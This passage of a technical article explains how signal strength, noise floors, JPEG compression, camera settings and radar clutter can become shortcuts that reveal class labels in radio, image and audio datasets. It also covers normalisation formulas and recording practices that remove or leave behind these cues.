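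Similarly, a team collecting speech can record patients and healthy speakers on the same days, in the same room, with the same microphone, distance and interviewer. Synthetic speech never passes through a room, so rotation cannot help. The best a team can do is give real and fake files the same amount of silence at the start and end, the same file format and the same compression history. Padding the fakes with digital zeros would give them a new marker, because a real microphone never records perfect silence.

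A fixed gain setting is simple and keeps real differences in strength visible, but it must be low enough that the strongest signal does not overload the receiver, since the distortion would mark the nearer class. Choosing the gain at random from the same list for every class prepares the network for receivers with other gains. Automatic gain control is the worst option. When it amplifies a distant transmitter's signal by 6 dB, it also amplifies the accompanying noise by 6 dB, so all recordings seem equally strong but the noise floor still varies with distance.

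The team should also record some background in each session, on each bench and at each gain, with the unit in place but not transmitting. For a detection task, this supplies a "nothing there" class with as many sessions as the others, which DroneRF lacks. For any task, the team can use these recordings to repeat Liu and colleagues' experiment deliberately, by labeling each one with the class of the unit on the bench and training a classifier on them. If the classifier beats guessing in sessions it has not seen, something other than the signal is marking the class.

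Fingerprinting needs more varied recordings because the classes are so similar. Based on the results of AlHazbi and Shen, a team should restart both radios between recordings, record again on other days and use several receivers for every transmitter. All devices should send the same content, without device addresses or error-checking bits that depend on them.

A log lets you check all this later. For each recording, it should contain the class, unit, session, time, position, gain setting, receiver and any restart, plus the signal and background levels in decibels before any normalisation. Every piece cut from a recording needs that recording's identifier to allow a grouped split, which keeps all pieces of one recording together. Shulman mentions a widely used radio benchmark whose pieces carry no such identifier, so nobody can now test it properly. Comparing the logged levels by class after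 the first session helps catch mistakes while fixing them means repeating one day of recording rather than the whole campaign.

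## Collecting and processing images without marking the classes

Several properties of a photograph can reveal its class in the way signal strength can for a radio signal, including brightness and contrast. Brightness is the average pixel value. Contrast is the spread of pixel values around that average, usually measured as their standard deviation, so it corresponds to the radio signal's amplitude.

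Images taken in dimmer light have a lower SNR. A camera sensor counts photons, and the count at each pixel varies randomly by about the square root of its average. If the average drops from 10,000 photons to 100, the variation rises from about 1% of the average to about 10%, and the SNR falls from 40 dB to 20 dB. Raising the camera's ISO setting brightens a dark picture but also amplifies the noise, as raising the gain on a receiver does.

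Blur and compression both remove fine detail. JPEG, the most common compressed format, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. The steps are larger for fine patterns, and lower quality settings make them larger still, so many fine patterns are rounded to zero. A network can detect this loss, though people rarely notice it.

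The best-known story about such a cue describes an experiment that nobody has found a record of. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks among trees. The network did well on held-out photographs but failed in the field, because the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the pictures without them on sunny days. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions, found that they disagree about the weather, the army and the outcome, and concluded that the story is probably a legend. It may have come from a real talk. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled, about fifty years later, hearing a speaker in Los Angeles describe a network that detected tanks. Fredkin pointed out from the audience that one picture was sunny and the other cloudy, so the network might have learned only to tell bright from dim. If the story began there, the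 weather explanation was Fredkin's suggestion, and no test ever confirmed it.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a deliberate version of the experiment. It used a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in which each class has its own colour tint. A standard network scored 16.5% on the tinted version and 94.8% on the ordinary photographs. The lower score is close to guessing, which implies that the tints in the test pictures no longer indicated the right class.

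### Frequency shortcuts

Some cues are harder to see than a tint. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues looked for cues in the spatial frequencies of images, where low frequencies describe broad shapes and high frequencies describe fine detail. They began with artificial images in which one class contained only a single band of frequencies. A network learned that class first, whether the band was the lowest or the highest. Earlier work on regression had found that networks learn low frequencies first, but in classification the order seems to depend more on which frequencies separate the classes.

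They then analysed ten classes of ImageNet photographs. Hummingbird pictures had less energy than the other classes at almost every frequency, so they are the weak signals in this dataset. Zebra pictures had more energy at middle and high frequencies. Networks learned to recognise both classes early in training.

Wang and colleagues tested which frequencies a trained network needed by removing one at a time and measuring how much the error grew. When they kept only the 5% of frequencies most important for zebras, a ResNet-18 recognised 80% of the zebras but labelled 12% of the other pictures as zebras. With the frequencies for container ships, it recognised 54% of the ships and labelled 19% of the other pictures as ships.

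The evidence that these shortcuts do harm is weaker. In one test, the network was shown drawings and models of horses, and its answer counted as correct only if it classified them as zebras, because the two animals have the same shape. It scored 3% on these images, compared with an average of 37% across the ten classes. But horses have no stripes, so a network that identified zebras perfectly would give the same answers. A photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes is better evidence, since the network classified it as a zebra with over 99% confidence, but it is only one picture.

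### Compression settings in ImageNet

Stripes at least belong to the zebra. The quality setting of a JPEG file has nothing to do with what the picture shows, and yet it can correlate with the class, because people who photograph similar things often use similar cameras, software and websites. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, measured this correlation in ImageNet with Cramér's V:

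V = √( χ² / (n · (m − 1)) )

Here χ² measures how far the number of images in each combination of class and setting is from the number expected if class and setting were independent, n is the number of images, and m is the smaller of the number of classes and the number of settings. V is 0 if class and setting are independent, and 1 if the class determines the setting. V was 0.047 for ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000.

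Part of each measured correlation is due to chance. In a finite dataset, V is above zero even when the two variables are independent, typically by about the square root of the ratio of classes to images. That is roughly 0.028 for ImageNet-1k, with 1.3 million images, and 0.039 for ImageNet-21k, with 14 million. Subtracting the square of this chance value from the square of the measured V, then taking the square root, leaves about 0.04 for ImageNet-1k and 0.05 for ImageNet-21k. ImageNet-21k still has the higher correlation, but both are weak.

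Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to compression than networks of the same design pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The two datasets also differ in size and number of classes, so Stojnić and colleagues created a correlation between compression setting and class within ImageNet-1k. They combined 11 JPEG quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two ways of storing colour to get 22 settings, and randomly assigned one to each class. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and otherwise one of the 22 at random. At p = 50%, about 52% of the images in a class have that class's setting.

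Even at p = 100%, a classifier given only the setting would be right just 2.2% of the time, because about 45 classes share each setting. But the setting greatly helps a network that also receives the image, because it reduces the number of possible classes from 1,000 to about 45.

They trained a ResNet-50 at each of seven values of p and tested each model on two sets of images. On the original test images, weak correlations did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but accuracy fell more and more as p increased. On test images with the same link between class and setting as the training images, accuracy rose with p. A team that split such a dataset at random into training and test images would see only this rise.

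They also measured how much compression interferes with a network's recognition of the subject. In this test, each picture gets the label of the most similar pictures in a reference set. They compared the accuracy when reference pictures of the right class had the same compression setting as the test picture with the accuracy when those of the wrong classes did. The gap widened as p increased. The trend was the same when they resized the images instead of recompressing them and when they used other network designs. Tying some classes completely to a setting seemed to have a stronger effect than tying a similar share of the images in every class, so datasets in which one class comes from a single source may be especially vulnerable.

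As p increased, the network's features also contained more information about resizing, camera maker and lens aperture, although nobody had linked any of these to the class. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the early layers carry information about compression, which the deeper layers gradually lose. When the network was trained with a strong correlation, its deeper layers kept this information, along with information about resizing, so it seems to have learned to preserve faint detail in general.

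### Camera settings in captioned photographs

Camera settings often depend on the subject. For example, a photographer needs a long lens for distant players at a football match, but not for a building plot. Stojnić and colleagues found such differences in Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, about 40 million of which still have a record of the camera settings. Exposure times also differed between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens. This matters for signal strength because exposure time and ISO help determine how much noise a picture contains.

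They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and treated each combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure time and ISO as one setting. They then built three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each. V between topic and setting was 0.255 in a random subset, 0.396 in a subset that kept only the 40 most common topics for each setting, and 0.166 in a subset that evened out the topics within each setting.

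Networks were trained on each subset to match pictures with captions. Those trained with the strongest correlation were the most easily distracted by the type of camera and the worst at recognising ImageNet classes. Those trained with the weakest correlation were the best at recognising the classes and usually the least distracted. However, the selection also changed the mixture of topics, and a more even mixture may improve recognition by itself. It is less clear how a more even mixture would make a network less sensitive to cameras, so the lower sensitivity is stronger evidence that weakening the correlation helped.

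### Making a network less sensitive

Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies on networks trained on the original ImageNet-1k. The first is augmentation, which here means randomly changing the colours of training pictures, blurring them and turning some grey. The second adds a layer to a trained network. A small classifier learns to predict the compression setting from the layer's output, and the layer learns to change that output until the classifier's predictions are spread evenly over all settings. The classifier and the layer train alternately for ten rounds. In the table, distraction is the gap between the favourable and unfavourable versions of a test, in percentage points.

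| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Distraction by compression | Distraction by resizing | Distraction by camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Extra augmentation | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The added layer was trained only against compression, yet it also reduced the distraction caused by resizing and by cameras. In contrast, Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that suppressing one shortcut made networks rely more on others. Both findings may be right. Compression, resizing and cameras all leave traces in the same fine detail, so one remedy can work against all three. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* studied visible cues, such as backgrounds and watermarks, which have less in common. A new shortcut also appeared in the frequency experiments, where Wang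 and colleagues trained on pictures with altered textures and almost removed the zebra shortcut, but found another for Siamese cats.

The two remedies lowered accuracy by one or two points, and they reduced but did not eliminate the information about compression. With both in place, a simple classifier could still pick a picture's compression level out of six with 25% accuracy, compared with 37% before and 17% for guessing. The extra augmentation also raised accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4% to 30.0%, but this gain may have little to do with compression, since training on grey and blurred pictures prepares a classifier fairly directly for sketches.

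### Compression and size in generated-image detection

Some tasks require a network to use faint detail. Programs that detect AI-generated pictures look for small irregularities left by the generator, and compression alters the same detail. Stojnić and colleagues found that their compression-sensitive networks were better at this task. Blurring the training pictures could remove these irregularities along with the traces of compression, so it is especially important that the dataset doesn't link compression to the class.

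Most datasets for detecting generated images linked file format to class. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists six in which the real photographs were mostly JPEG files and the generated pictures were PNG files, which are lossless. One of them was GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs with pictures from eight generators. When the researchers compressed the generated pictures, even at a high quality setting of 95, detectors trained on GenImage often classified them as real.

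That result alone is weak evidence that the detector relies on compression, since compression may have destroyed the traces of the generator. They therefore tested a detector on uncompressed photographs of real faces, which contain no such traces, and on compressed copies of them. It classified 80% of the photographs as real when they were uncompressed, 95% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. This increase is good evidence that the detector had learned to treat compression as a sign that an image is real.

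Size was a second cue, because each generator produces pictures of a fixed size while photographs vary. The detector resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on the original size. A detector trained on 128-pixel pictures from the generator BigGAN made most of its mistakes on real photographs of about that size.

Grommelt and colleagues then built a training set in which all pictures had JPEG quality 96 and similar sizes. When detectors were trained on one generator and tested on all eight, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a second network, although the new training set was less than a quarter as large. The researchers also changed the cropping and compressed the PNG test files, so the gain does not come from the training data alone. In one case accuracy fell by about 7 points, because detectors trained on Stable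 Diffusion had previously relied partly on image size to recognize pictures from Wukong, which also produces 512-pixel images.

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) deliberately introduced the compression cue in *BIAS-ID*. They trained three detectors on the same real and generated pictures. Each detector scores pictures from 0 (real) to 1 (generated), and the table lists how much compression changed the average score on test pictures.

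| Compression in the training data | Change for real pictures | Change for generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random quality in both classes | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Real pictures only | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Generated pictures only | +0.62 | +0.25 |

For the second and third detectors, compression moved the scores of both classes towards the class that had been compressed in training. If compression only hid the generator's traces, the scores of the two classes would have moved towards each other, as they did slightly for the first detector. Ricker and colleagues also tested six published detectors for sensitivity to compression, resizing, rotation and loss of colour, and found bias in all of them. One detector's accuracy on one pair of datasets improved under compression while its scores drifted towards "real", so accuracy alone would not have revealed the bias.

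A format difference can also make robustness tests misleading. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a GenImage test in which strong compression seemed to help a detector. The real photographs were already JPEG files, so the compression changed them less than it changed the generated ones.

### Why the same compression is not always enough

Saving every image as JPEG is not enough if the compression settings differ between classes. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set in which both classes were JPEG files, but all the real pictures examined had one quantization table (the rounding steps used in compression) and all the generated ones had another. A program could separate the classes from the file headers alone.

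Compressing both classes again with identical settings leaves traces of the earlier difference. Suppose the first compression rounded a pattern's strength to multiples of 10 and the second rounds it to multiples of 7. The values 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 become 0, 7, 21, 28 and 42, so 14 and 35 never occur. A picture compressed only once, in steps of 7, can have those values, so the gaps reveal which pictures had the earlier compression. Grommelt and colleagues point out that random compression during training has the same weakness. It also makes the quality levels of the two classes overlap more without making them equal.

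Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tried the obvious repairs one after another. Their data consisted of about 170,000 photographs from product reviews, which the hosting service had saved as WebP, and about 17,000 generated pictures saved as JPEG. They scored detectors by PR-AUC, which summarises how many generated pictures a detector finds and how many of its alarms are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.09 on this data.

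Their best detector scored 0.9999, but its score fell to 0.73 when they converted the generated test pictures to WebP. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 in the same test. This suggests the conversion had not destroyed the evidence, although those detectors were already weak on these pictures.

Next they converted the generated training pictures to WebP and trained the detector again. It scored 0.998 on converted test pictures, but it found only a quarter of the generated pictures in their original format and labelled the rest "real". It had apparently learned to recognise the researchers' conversion, which only the generated pictures had gone through.

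Finally, they put both classes through the same resizing and WebP compression. On files in their original formats, the average PR-AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.89. Over three training runs of each version, they could attribute the whole gain to the symmetric processing. The detector's classification of a third of the pictures still changed under at least one of eight compression histories. A set of 44 hand-designed statistics, many of them sensitive to compression, could also still separate the classes to some extent. Some of that separation may be real evidence of generation, because the same statistics respond to both compression and generation.

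*Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), a survey, instead recommends estimating the quality at which each real image was compressed and compressing the generated images to match. In principle this is better, because it gives both classes the same history rather than only the same final step. But it depends on the estimate, and images from the web may have been saved and resized several times in ways nobody can reconstruct. Applying the same final step to both classes doesn't require knowing their history, and the two methods can be combined.

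### Aligned pairs of real and generated pictures

Real and generated pictures with matching formats and sizes still differ in subject, so some datasets pair each real picture with a generated one. The simplest method is to generate a picture from the real one's caption. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses this method and has 96,000 real and generated pictures with captions. A ResNet-50 scored 0.80 on it. A caption fixes the subject only roughly and does not control fine detail.

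Passing the real picture through part of a generator gives a closer match. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) compared detectors trained on several kinds of pairs. They tested each detector on ten sets of pictures, including some from social networks, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and generated pictures.

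| Generated half of each training pair | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Made from the caption | 61.9% | 93.5% |
| Real picture, encoded and decoded | 80.7% | 94.6% |
| Real picture, regenerated by a full diffusion process | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| The same, plus replaced objects and other augmentation | 96.4% | 99.3% |

Closer pairs hardly changed the AUC, which measures only how well a detector ranks generated pictures above real ones. They mainly moved the scores to the correct side of the decision threshold, which a detector needs if nobody can recalibrate it for every new generator. The last 15 points came from augmentation, so alignment explains only part of the improvement.

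A reconstructed image can still differ from its original in a way that reveals its class. Real images have usually lost fine detail to JPEG compression, and an image generator's decoder puts fine detail back, so the two classes differ in signal strength at high frequencies. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found that an existing detector detected 93% of such reconstructions, but far fewer after they removed the highest frequencies.

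Chen and colleagues copied the highest frequencies of each real picture into its reconstruction and then blended in some of the real picture's pixels. Balanced accuracy rose from 86.2% to 95.5% on GenImage with matched compression, from 85.2% to 94.6% on Synthbuster, whose real photographs are uncompressed, and from 62.8% to 74.3% on Chameleon, which was collected from the internet.

The Synthbuster scores support their explanation. Before the correction, accuracy was almost exactly 86% for eight of the nine generators. That would happen if the detector found nearly all the generated pictures but mistook about 28% of the real photographs for generated ones, since the average of 100% and 72% is 86%. Uncompressed photographs contain a lot of fine detail, so a detector that had learned to associate such detail with generated pictures would misclassify some of these photographs.

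Pairs made with a single generator also expose a detector only to that generator's irregularities, so it may miss those of others, as *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) points out.

### Clutter in radar images

The cue in the detection datasets came from how people stored the pictures, but in radar images of vehicles it comes from where the vehicles stood. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path, and engineers call the echoes from soil and plants around a target "clutter". MSTAR, the standard test for recognising vehicles, has images of ten military vehicles. In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues showed that several methods did well on it by using clutter that was the same in the training and test images.

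In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) repeated the test with a modern network and a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, which has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained and tested the network on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blanked out, and on images that showed only the square.

| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
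|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

For MSTAR, the accuracy without the vehicle comes from a border of ground only 16 pixels wide. Overall brightness cannot explain the result, because Shaya stretched the contrast of every image to the same range, using only the visible pixels. The position of the blanked square explains little of it, since a network given only the square's outline was right 5.2% of the time on ATRNet-STAR.

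In new scenes, the network's accuracy without the vehicle fell to 6.9%. A vehicle's radar shadow could extend beyond the square and reveal the vehicle's shape, but it would do so in new scenes too, so the network had mostly learned the ground. It was more accurate in new scenes when the ground was completely hidden.

The 63.3% figure may overstate how much the ground differs between classes in general. The official ATRNet-STAR split for same-scene tests is random, and images of a vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly identical, so the network may have recognised particular patches of ground from training. The drone recordings have the same problem with recording sessions.

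Pretraining on radar images did not stop a network from classifying vehicles by their surroundings. On images without the vehicle, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, higher than the network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two scored about the same on whole images. Shaya suggests that the radar pretraining may have taught the network to represent terrain well, but did not test this.

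### Rules for collecting and processing

The schedule for recording radio signals also works for cameras, as long as places and light vary in the same way for every class. A team that photographs vehicles should place each one in the same spots. If two classes never share a background, later processing can hide the background, but the network can't learn from the images that the background is irrelevant.

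Exposure and ISO settings for every class should come from the same list. Automatic exposure, like automatic gain control, evens out the signal level but not the noise. If the camera can save raw files, the team should keep them so it can repeat every later step.

For pictures from other sources, the first task is to list the files' format, quality, colour storage and size by class, including the quantization tables in JPEG headers. If a class comes from a single website, that website's processing affects every file in it, so it is better to draw each class from several sources and to use the same sources for all classes where possible.

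All pictures should then go through one program that does not receive the label. It crops, resizes and compresses them in the same order and with the same software. Where a setting should vary, the program can set it from a hash of the file name, a number that looks random but is always the same for a given name. Kuturin and colleagues assigned compression histories this way in one of their tests.

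Random assignment leaves small accidental differences between the classes. With four settings and 1,000 pictures in each of two classes, the best rule based on the setting alone would typically classify about 51.5% of those pictures correctly. Assigning each setting to exactly 250 pictures per class removes these differences. The program then needs the class labels to group the pictures, but it must still use the same settings for every class.

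If one class has already lost detail and no originals exist, the team should first resize and compress the other class in a similar way, then apply the same final step to both. Editing only one class is risky, as the WebP conversion showed, even when the edit is well meant. Kuturin and colleagues discarded review photographs with faces instead of blurring them, because the blur would have marked the real class. A team that does this should also remove images with faces from the other class, or the presence of faces will become a cue.

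How strong the final processing should be depends on the task. A network can usually recognise birds or vehicles without the finest detail, and substantially shrinking every picture removes many traces of cameras and compression. A detector of generated pictures needs that detail, so its training pictures should keep as much of it as the pictures it will be used on.

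## Normalising strength, and what normalisation leaves behind

Even a careful recording schedule rarely gives every class exactly the same signal levels, and data from other sources often has levels that nobody controlled. Most teams therefore normalise, or rescale, the examples before training. Whether this removes a difference between classes depends on the formula and on what caused the difference.

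### Three formulas

RMS normalisation divides every sample of an example by the example's root-mean-square amplitude. For samples x₁ to x_N,

x′ₙ = xₙ / √( (1/N) · Σₖ |xₖ|² )

Every example then has an average power of 1. Peak normalisation divides by the largest amplitude instead, so that every example has a peak of 1:

x′ₙ = xₙ / maxₖ |xₖ|

Dataset-wide normalisation uses the mean m and standard deviation s of all samples in the training set:

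x′ₙ = (xₙ − m) / s

If the type A recordings are 6 dB stronger than the type B recordings, RMS normalisation removes the gap. Peak normalisation also removes it if the peaks of both types are equally far above their averages. Dataset-wide normalisation leaves the full 6 dB because it divides both types by the same number. Batch normalisation, a common network layer, also leaves the full gap because it scales all the examples in a training batch by the same factors.

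Dataset-wide scaling is still useful, because networks often train better when their inputs are neither very large nor very small. *SuperNNova* (2019), a program that classifies exploding stars by how their brightness changes, was 94.2% accurate without normalisation and 96.1% with one scaling for the whole dataset. That scaling keeps the differences in brightness between stars.

Radio researchers mostly use the RMS formula. Shen and colleagues call it a standard operation in radio fingerprinting. *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments* (Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux, 2020) applies it to four versions of RadioML and to its own simulated signals. *A Novel Statistical Analysis Method for Radiation Source Classification* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it on RadioML 2018 to reduce the effect of signal strength. The formula also removes differences in total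 power caused by the coordinates of the constellation points.

### The noise floor after scaling

Like any change of gain, normalisation leaves the SNR of an example unchanged. After RMS normalisation the total power is 1, and the noise makes up this share of it:

noise share = 1 / (1 + SNR)

Here the SNR is a plain ratio, not a value in decibels.

| SNR | Noise share of the power | Noise floor after scaling |
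|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 50% | −3.0 dB |
| 10 dB | 9.1% | −10.4 dB |
| 20 dB | 1.0% | −20.0 dB |

Suppose recordings from the near bench have an SNR of 20 dB and those from the far bench 14 dB. After normalisation, noise makes up 1.0% of the power in the near recordings and 3.8% in the far ones. The 6 dB gap in signal level has become a 5.9 dB gap in noise floor, which a network can use to separate the classes.

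The noise floor is easy to measure when the signal leaves part of the recorded band empty, because a filter that passes only the empty part outputs only noise. If half the band is empty and the example has 4,096 samples, the filter's average output power is typically within 0.1 dB of its true value. The stronger of the two 1024-QAM signals that Boegner and colleagues compared stood out in the same way.

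At very low SNR, the noise floor is a weaker cue to the SNR. It changes by only 0.4 dB between SNRs of −10 and −20 dB, because nearly all the power is noise in both cases. The signal's share of the power still falls from 9% to 1%, but a network has to detect the signal in the noise to measure that drop.

Whether RMS normalisation removes a level difference therefore depends on its cause. If someone turned up the receiver's gain for one class, signal and noise usually rose together, and normalisation undoes the change. If one class was closer to the antenna, only its signal was stronger, so after normalisation that class has less noise than the others.

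In *End-to-End Radio Fingerprinting with Neural Networks*, Dreifuerst, Graff and colleagues (2020) measured how much a network can still learn about distance after normalisation. They took recordings of 16 radios of the same model at 11 distances between 2 and 62 feet, cut them into windows of 256 samples and normalised each window. A network trained to predict the distance was right more than 98% of the time.

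The noise floor is unlikely to be the only reason. In open space, a signal at 56 feet is 0.9 dB stronger than one at 62 feet, a difference that is hard to measure in 256 samples. Reflections also differ from place to place, and normalisation doesn't remove them. The network may also have recognised individual recordings, since there were only two short ones of each radio at each distance. A combined system, which predicted the distance and then the device, correctly identified more than 95% of devices on the run it was trained on but fewer than 25% on the other run. The two runs were recorded a few minutes apart.

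Scaling also leaves traces of the recording equipment. A digital receiver loses about one bit of resolution each time the signal's amplitude halves, so a recording that is 36 dB weaker than another uses 1/64 as many amplitude steps. Scaling it up to match the other makes those steps 64 times wider. A signal that overloaded the receiver keeps its flattened peaks when scaled down.

Even values too small to hear can reveal a label. *PERSA+* (Vrysis, Thoidis and colleagues, 2021) describes a network for recognising ten speakers whose accuracy jumped from about 60% to more than 95%. A software bug had written values unique to each file into the high frequencies of the spectrograms. Those values made up less than 1% of each example and were below −90 dBFS (decibels relative to the largest value a file can hold). Pieces of the same file were in both the training and test sets, so the network could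 recognise the file instead of the voice. Taking the logarithm of a spectrogram, as most audio systems do, makes such faint values much easier for a network to use.

### Clues that scaling creates

Peak normalisation can introduce a difference in average power between signals that arrived equally strong. A frequency-modulated signal has a constant amplitude, so its peak power equals its average power. A multi-carrier signal such as OFDM may have peaks 10 dB above its average. After both are scaled to a peak power of 1, the frequency-modulated signal has an average power of 1 and the multi-carrier signal has an average power of 0.1.

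Peak normalisation scales each example according to its highest peak, so a disturbance can change the level of the whole example. A single click with twice the amplitude of the signal's highest peak lowers everything else by 6 dB. If a faulty power supply produced clicks while a team recorded one class, that class would come out quieter.

The length of an example has a similar effect. In Gaussian noise, the strongest of 128 samples is on average about 7 dB above the mean power, and the strongest of 4,096 is more than 9 dB above it. Peak normalisation therefore makes long noisy examples about 2 dB quieter than short ones.

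Padding affects RMS normalisation too. If the program calculates the RMS over the whole 900-sample window in the earlier radar example, a 25-sample pulse ends up 15.6 dB stronger than one that fills the window. Calculating it over the pulse alone gives both pulses the same power, but their average power over the window then differs by 15.6 dB. No divisor removes both differences, so if duration is a nuisance, the program has to crop all the signals to the same length.

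In Sig53, random resampling can leave a quarter of an example filled with zeros. If the RMS calculation includes those zeros, normalisation makes the rest of the example 1.2 dB stronger. A classifier can't use this increase to identify the class, because the resampling doesn't depend on the class.

Silence in speech recordings has the same effect as padding. In the earlier example of a three-second file with 1.2 seconds of silence, RMS normalisation over the whole file would make the speech 2.2 dB louder than normalising the speech alone. If a team trimmed the silence afterwards, the loudness of the remaining speech would still reflect how much silence there had been, so trimming should come first.

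In detection tasks, one class contains only noise. Before normalisation, those examples have the same noise floor as the others. If the signals have an SNR of 10 dB, normalisation leaves the noise-only examples with a noise floor 10.4 dB higher than that of the examples with a signal. A network can use this difference to detect signals without learning what they look like. It would then also react to strong interference, which lowers the normalised noise floor in the same way.

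Normalisation also helps with detection. A detector that compares received power with a fixed threshold raises more false alarms when the receiver is noisier than expected. After normalisation, white noise looks the same to a network at any power. *Spectrum Sensing Based on Deep Learning Classification for Cognitive Radios* (2019) describes a network that receives the power spectrum of a normalised signal. In simulations with uncertain noise power, its false-alarm rate stayed the same and its detection rate hardly changed.

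### Detecting air showers

Cosmic rays that hit the atmosphere set off cascades of particles called air showers, which emit very short radio pulses. In *Classification and Recovery of Radio Signals from Cosmic Ray Induced Air Showers*, Erdmann, Schlüter and Šmída (2019) trained a network to detect these pulses in simulated antenna recordings, each 1,000 samples long. Half the recordings contained only noise. They divided each recording by its standard deviation, which is the same as RMS normalisation when the mean is zero.

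They defined SNR as the pulse's highest amplitude divided by the RMS amplitude of the noise, and kept it fixed within each training run. The best network, trained at an SNR of 1.5, detected 45% of the pulses at that SNR, 68% at 2 and 84% at 2.5.

Training at a single SNR could have been risky, because the noise floor then drops by nearly the same amount in every recording with a pulse. Here the drop was small. If the pulse were a steady oscillation lasting 50 samples, it would lower the noise floor by about 0.2 dB at an SNR of 1.5 and by 2 dB at an SNR of 5. A signal that filled the recording would have lowered it much more. The network also detected more pulses as the SNR rose above its training value, so it had not simply learned to recognise one noise level.

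Erdmann and colleagues also report that false alarms stayed below 0.2% at SNRs the networks had not trained on. This result is less informative than it seems, because false alarms are measured on recordings without a pulse. Those recordings have no SNR, so the tests mostly repeated the same measurement with new noise.

A second network, which removed the noise and reconstructed the pulse, used peak normalisation so that weak pulses would keep their distinct features. In a weak recording, though, the highest peak may be noise. Under a similar definition of SNR, pure noise has an average SNR of 2.7, so noise often sets the scale for pulses weaker than that.

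### Networks trained with and without normalisation

Few experiments compare the same network with and without per-example normalisation, and none described here clearly does so on data where strength indicates the class. The closest comparison is in *PERSA+*, where Vrysis and colleagues trained a small network to classify sounds as speech, music or other. One version of their method takes the logarithm of each spectrogram and subtracts its mean. The logarithm turns a gain into a constant added to every value, which the subtraction then removes.

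They compared it with random gain during training and with PCEN (per-channel energy normalisation), which acts as an automatic gain control on each frequency band. They tested all of these on the original recordings and on a copy with the volume lowered by 0, 10, 20 or 30 dB.

| Treatment | Original levels | Changed levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 79.8% |
| Random gain of ±30 dB in training | 85.9% | 81.4% |
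| Mean subtracted from each example | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| PCEN | 84.4% | 85.1% |

Normalisation preserved nearly all of the accuracy, while random gain helped only slightly. How much we can learn about shortcuts from this depends on how they assigned the gains. They divided the data into three parts, or folds, and write that the gain varied "for each fold and class". If all recordings of a class had the same gain within a fold, the networks could have learned to identify classes by level in training, then made errors in testing because the gains were different. If each recording had its own gain, the experiment measured only how well the networks coped with different levels.

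Two other audio studies provide indirect evidence. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, predicted how arousing people find music and environmental sounds, using models trained on one collection and tested on another. Each collection had its own typical loudness, which made the models seem to transfer better than they did. Zhang and Yao therefore set every recording to the same loudness, −23 LUFS (a unit weighted to match human hearing). Matching overall loudness doesn't equalise the level in each frequency band, however. The acoustic measures that had opposite relationships with arousal in music and in environmental sound were all measures of absolute spectral level.

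*BAT* (2024) describes a network that recognises sounds and estimates how far away they are. Normalisation barely changed its recognition score, from 51.1% to 51.4%, but reduced its distance errors from 39.6% to 26.9%. Loudness is an ambiguous cue to distance, because a loud source far away can sound as strong as a quiet one nearby. Reverberation also depends on distance, and it remains after normalisation. Without reverberation in the recordings, the distance estimates were close to random.

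Some projects normalise without testing the effect. *FSD50K-Solo* (2026), for instance, sets sound recordings to an RMS level of −26 dBFS to reduce bias from differences in amplitude. This is reasonable, but a good result afterwards doesn't show whether the network would have used loudness without normalisation.

### When absolute strength carries information

Normalising each example discards its absolute strength, which is sometimes part of the evidence. For example, the amplitude of an air-shower pulse depends on the energy of the cosmic ray. Anyone who wants to calculate that energy after normalising has to save the divisor and multiply by it.

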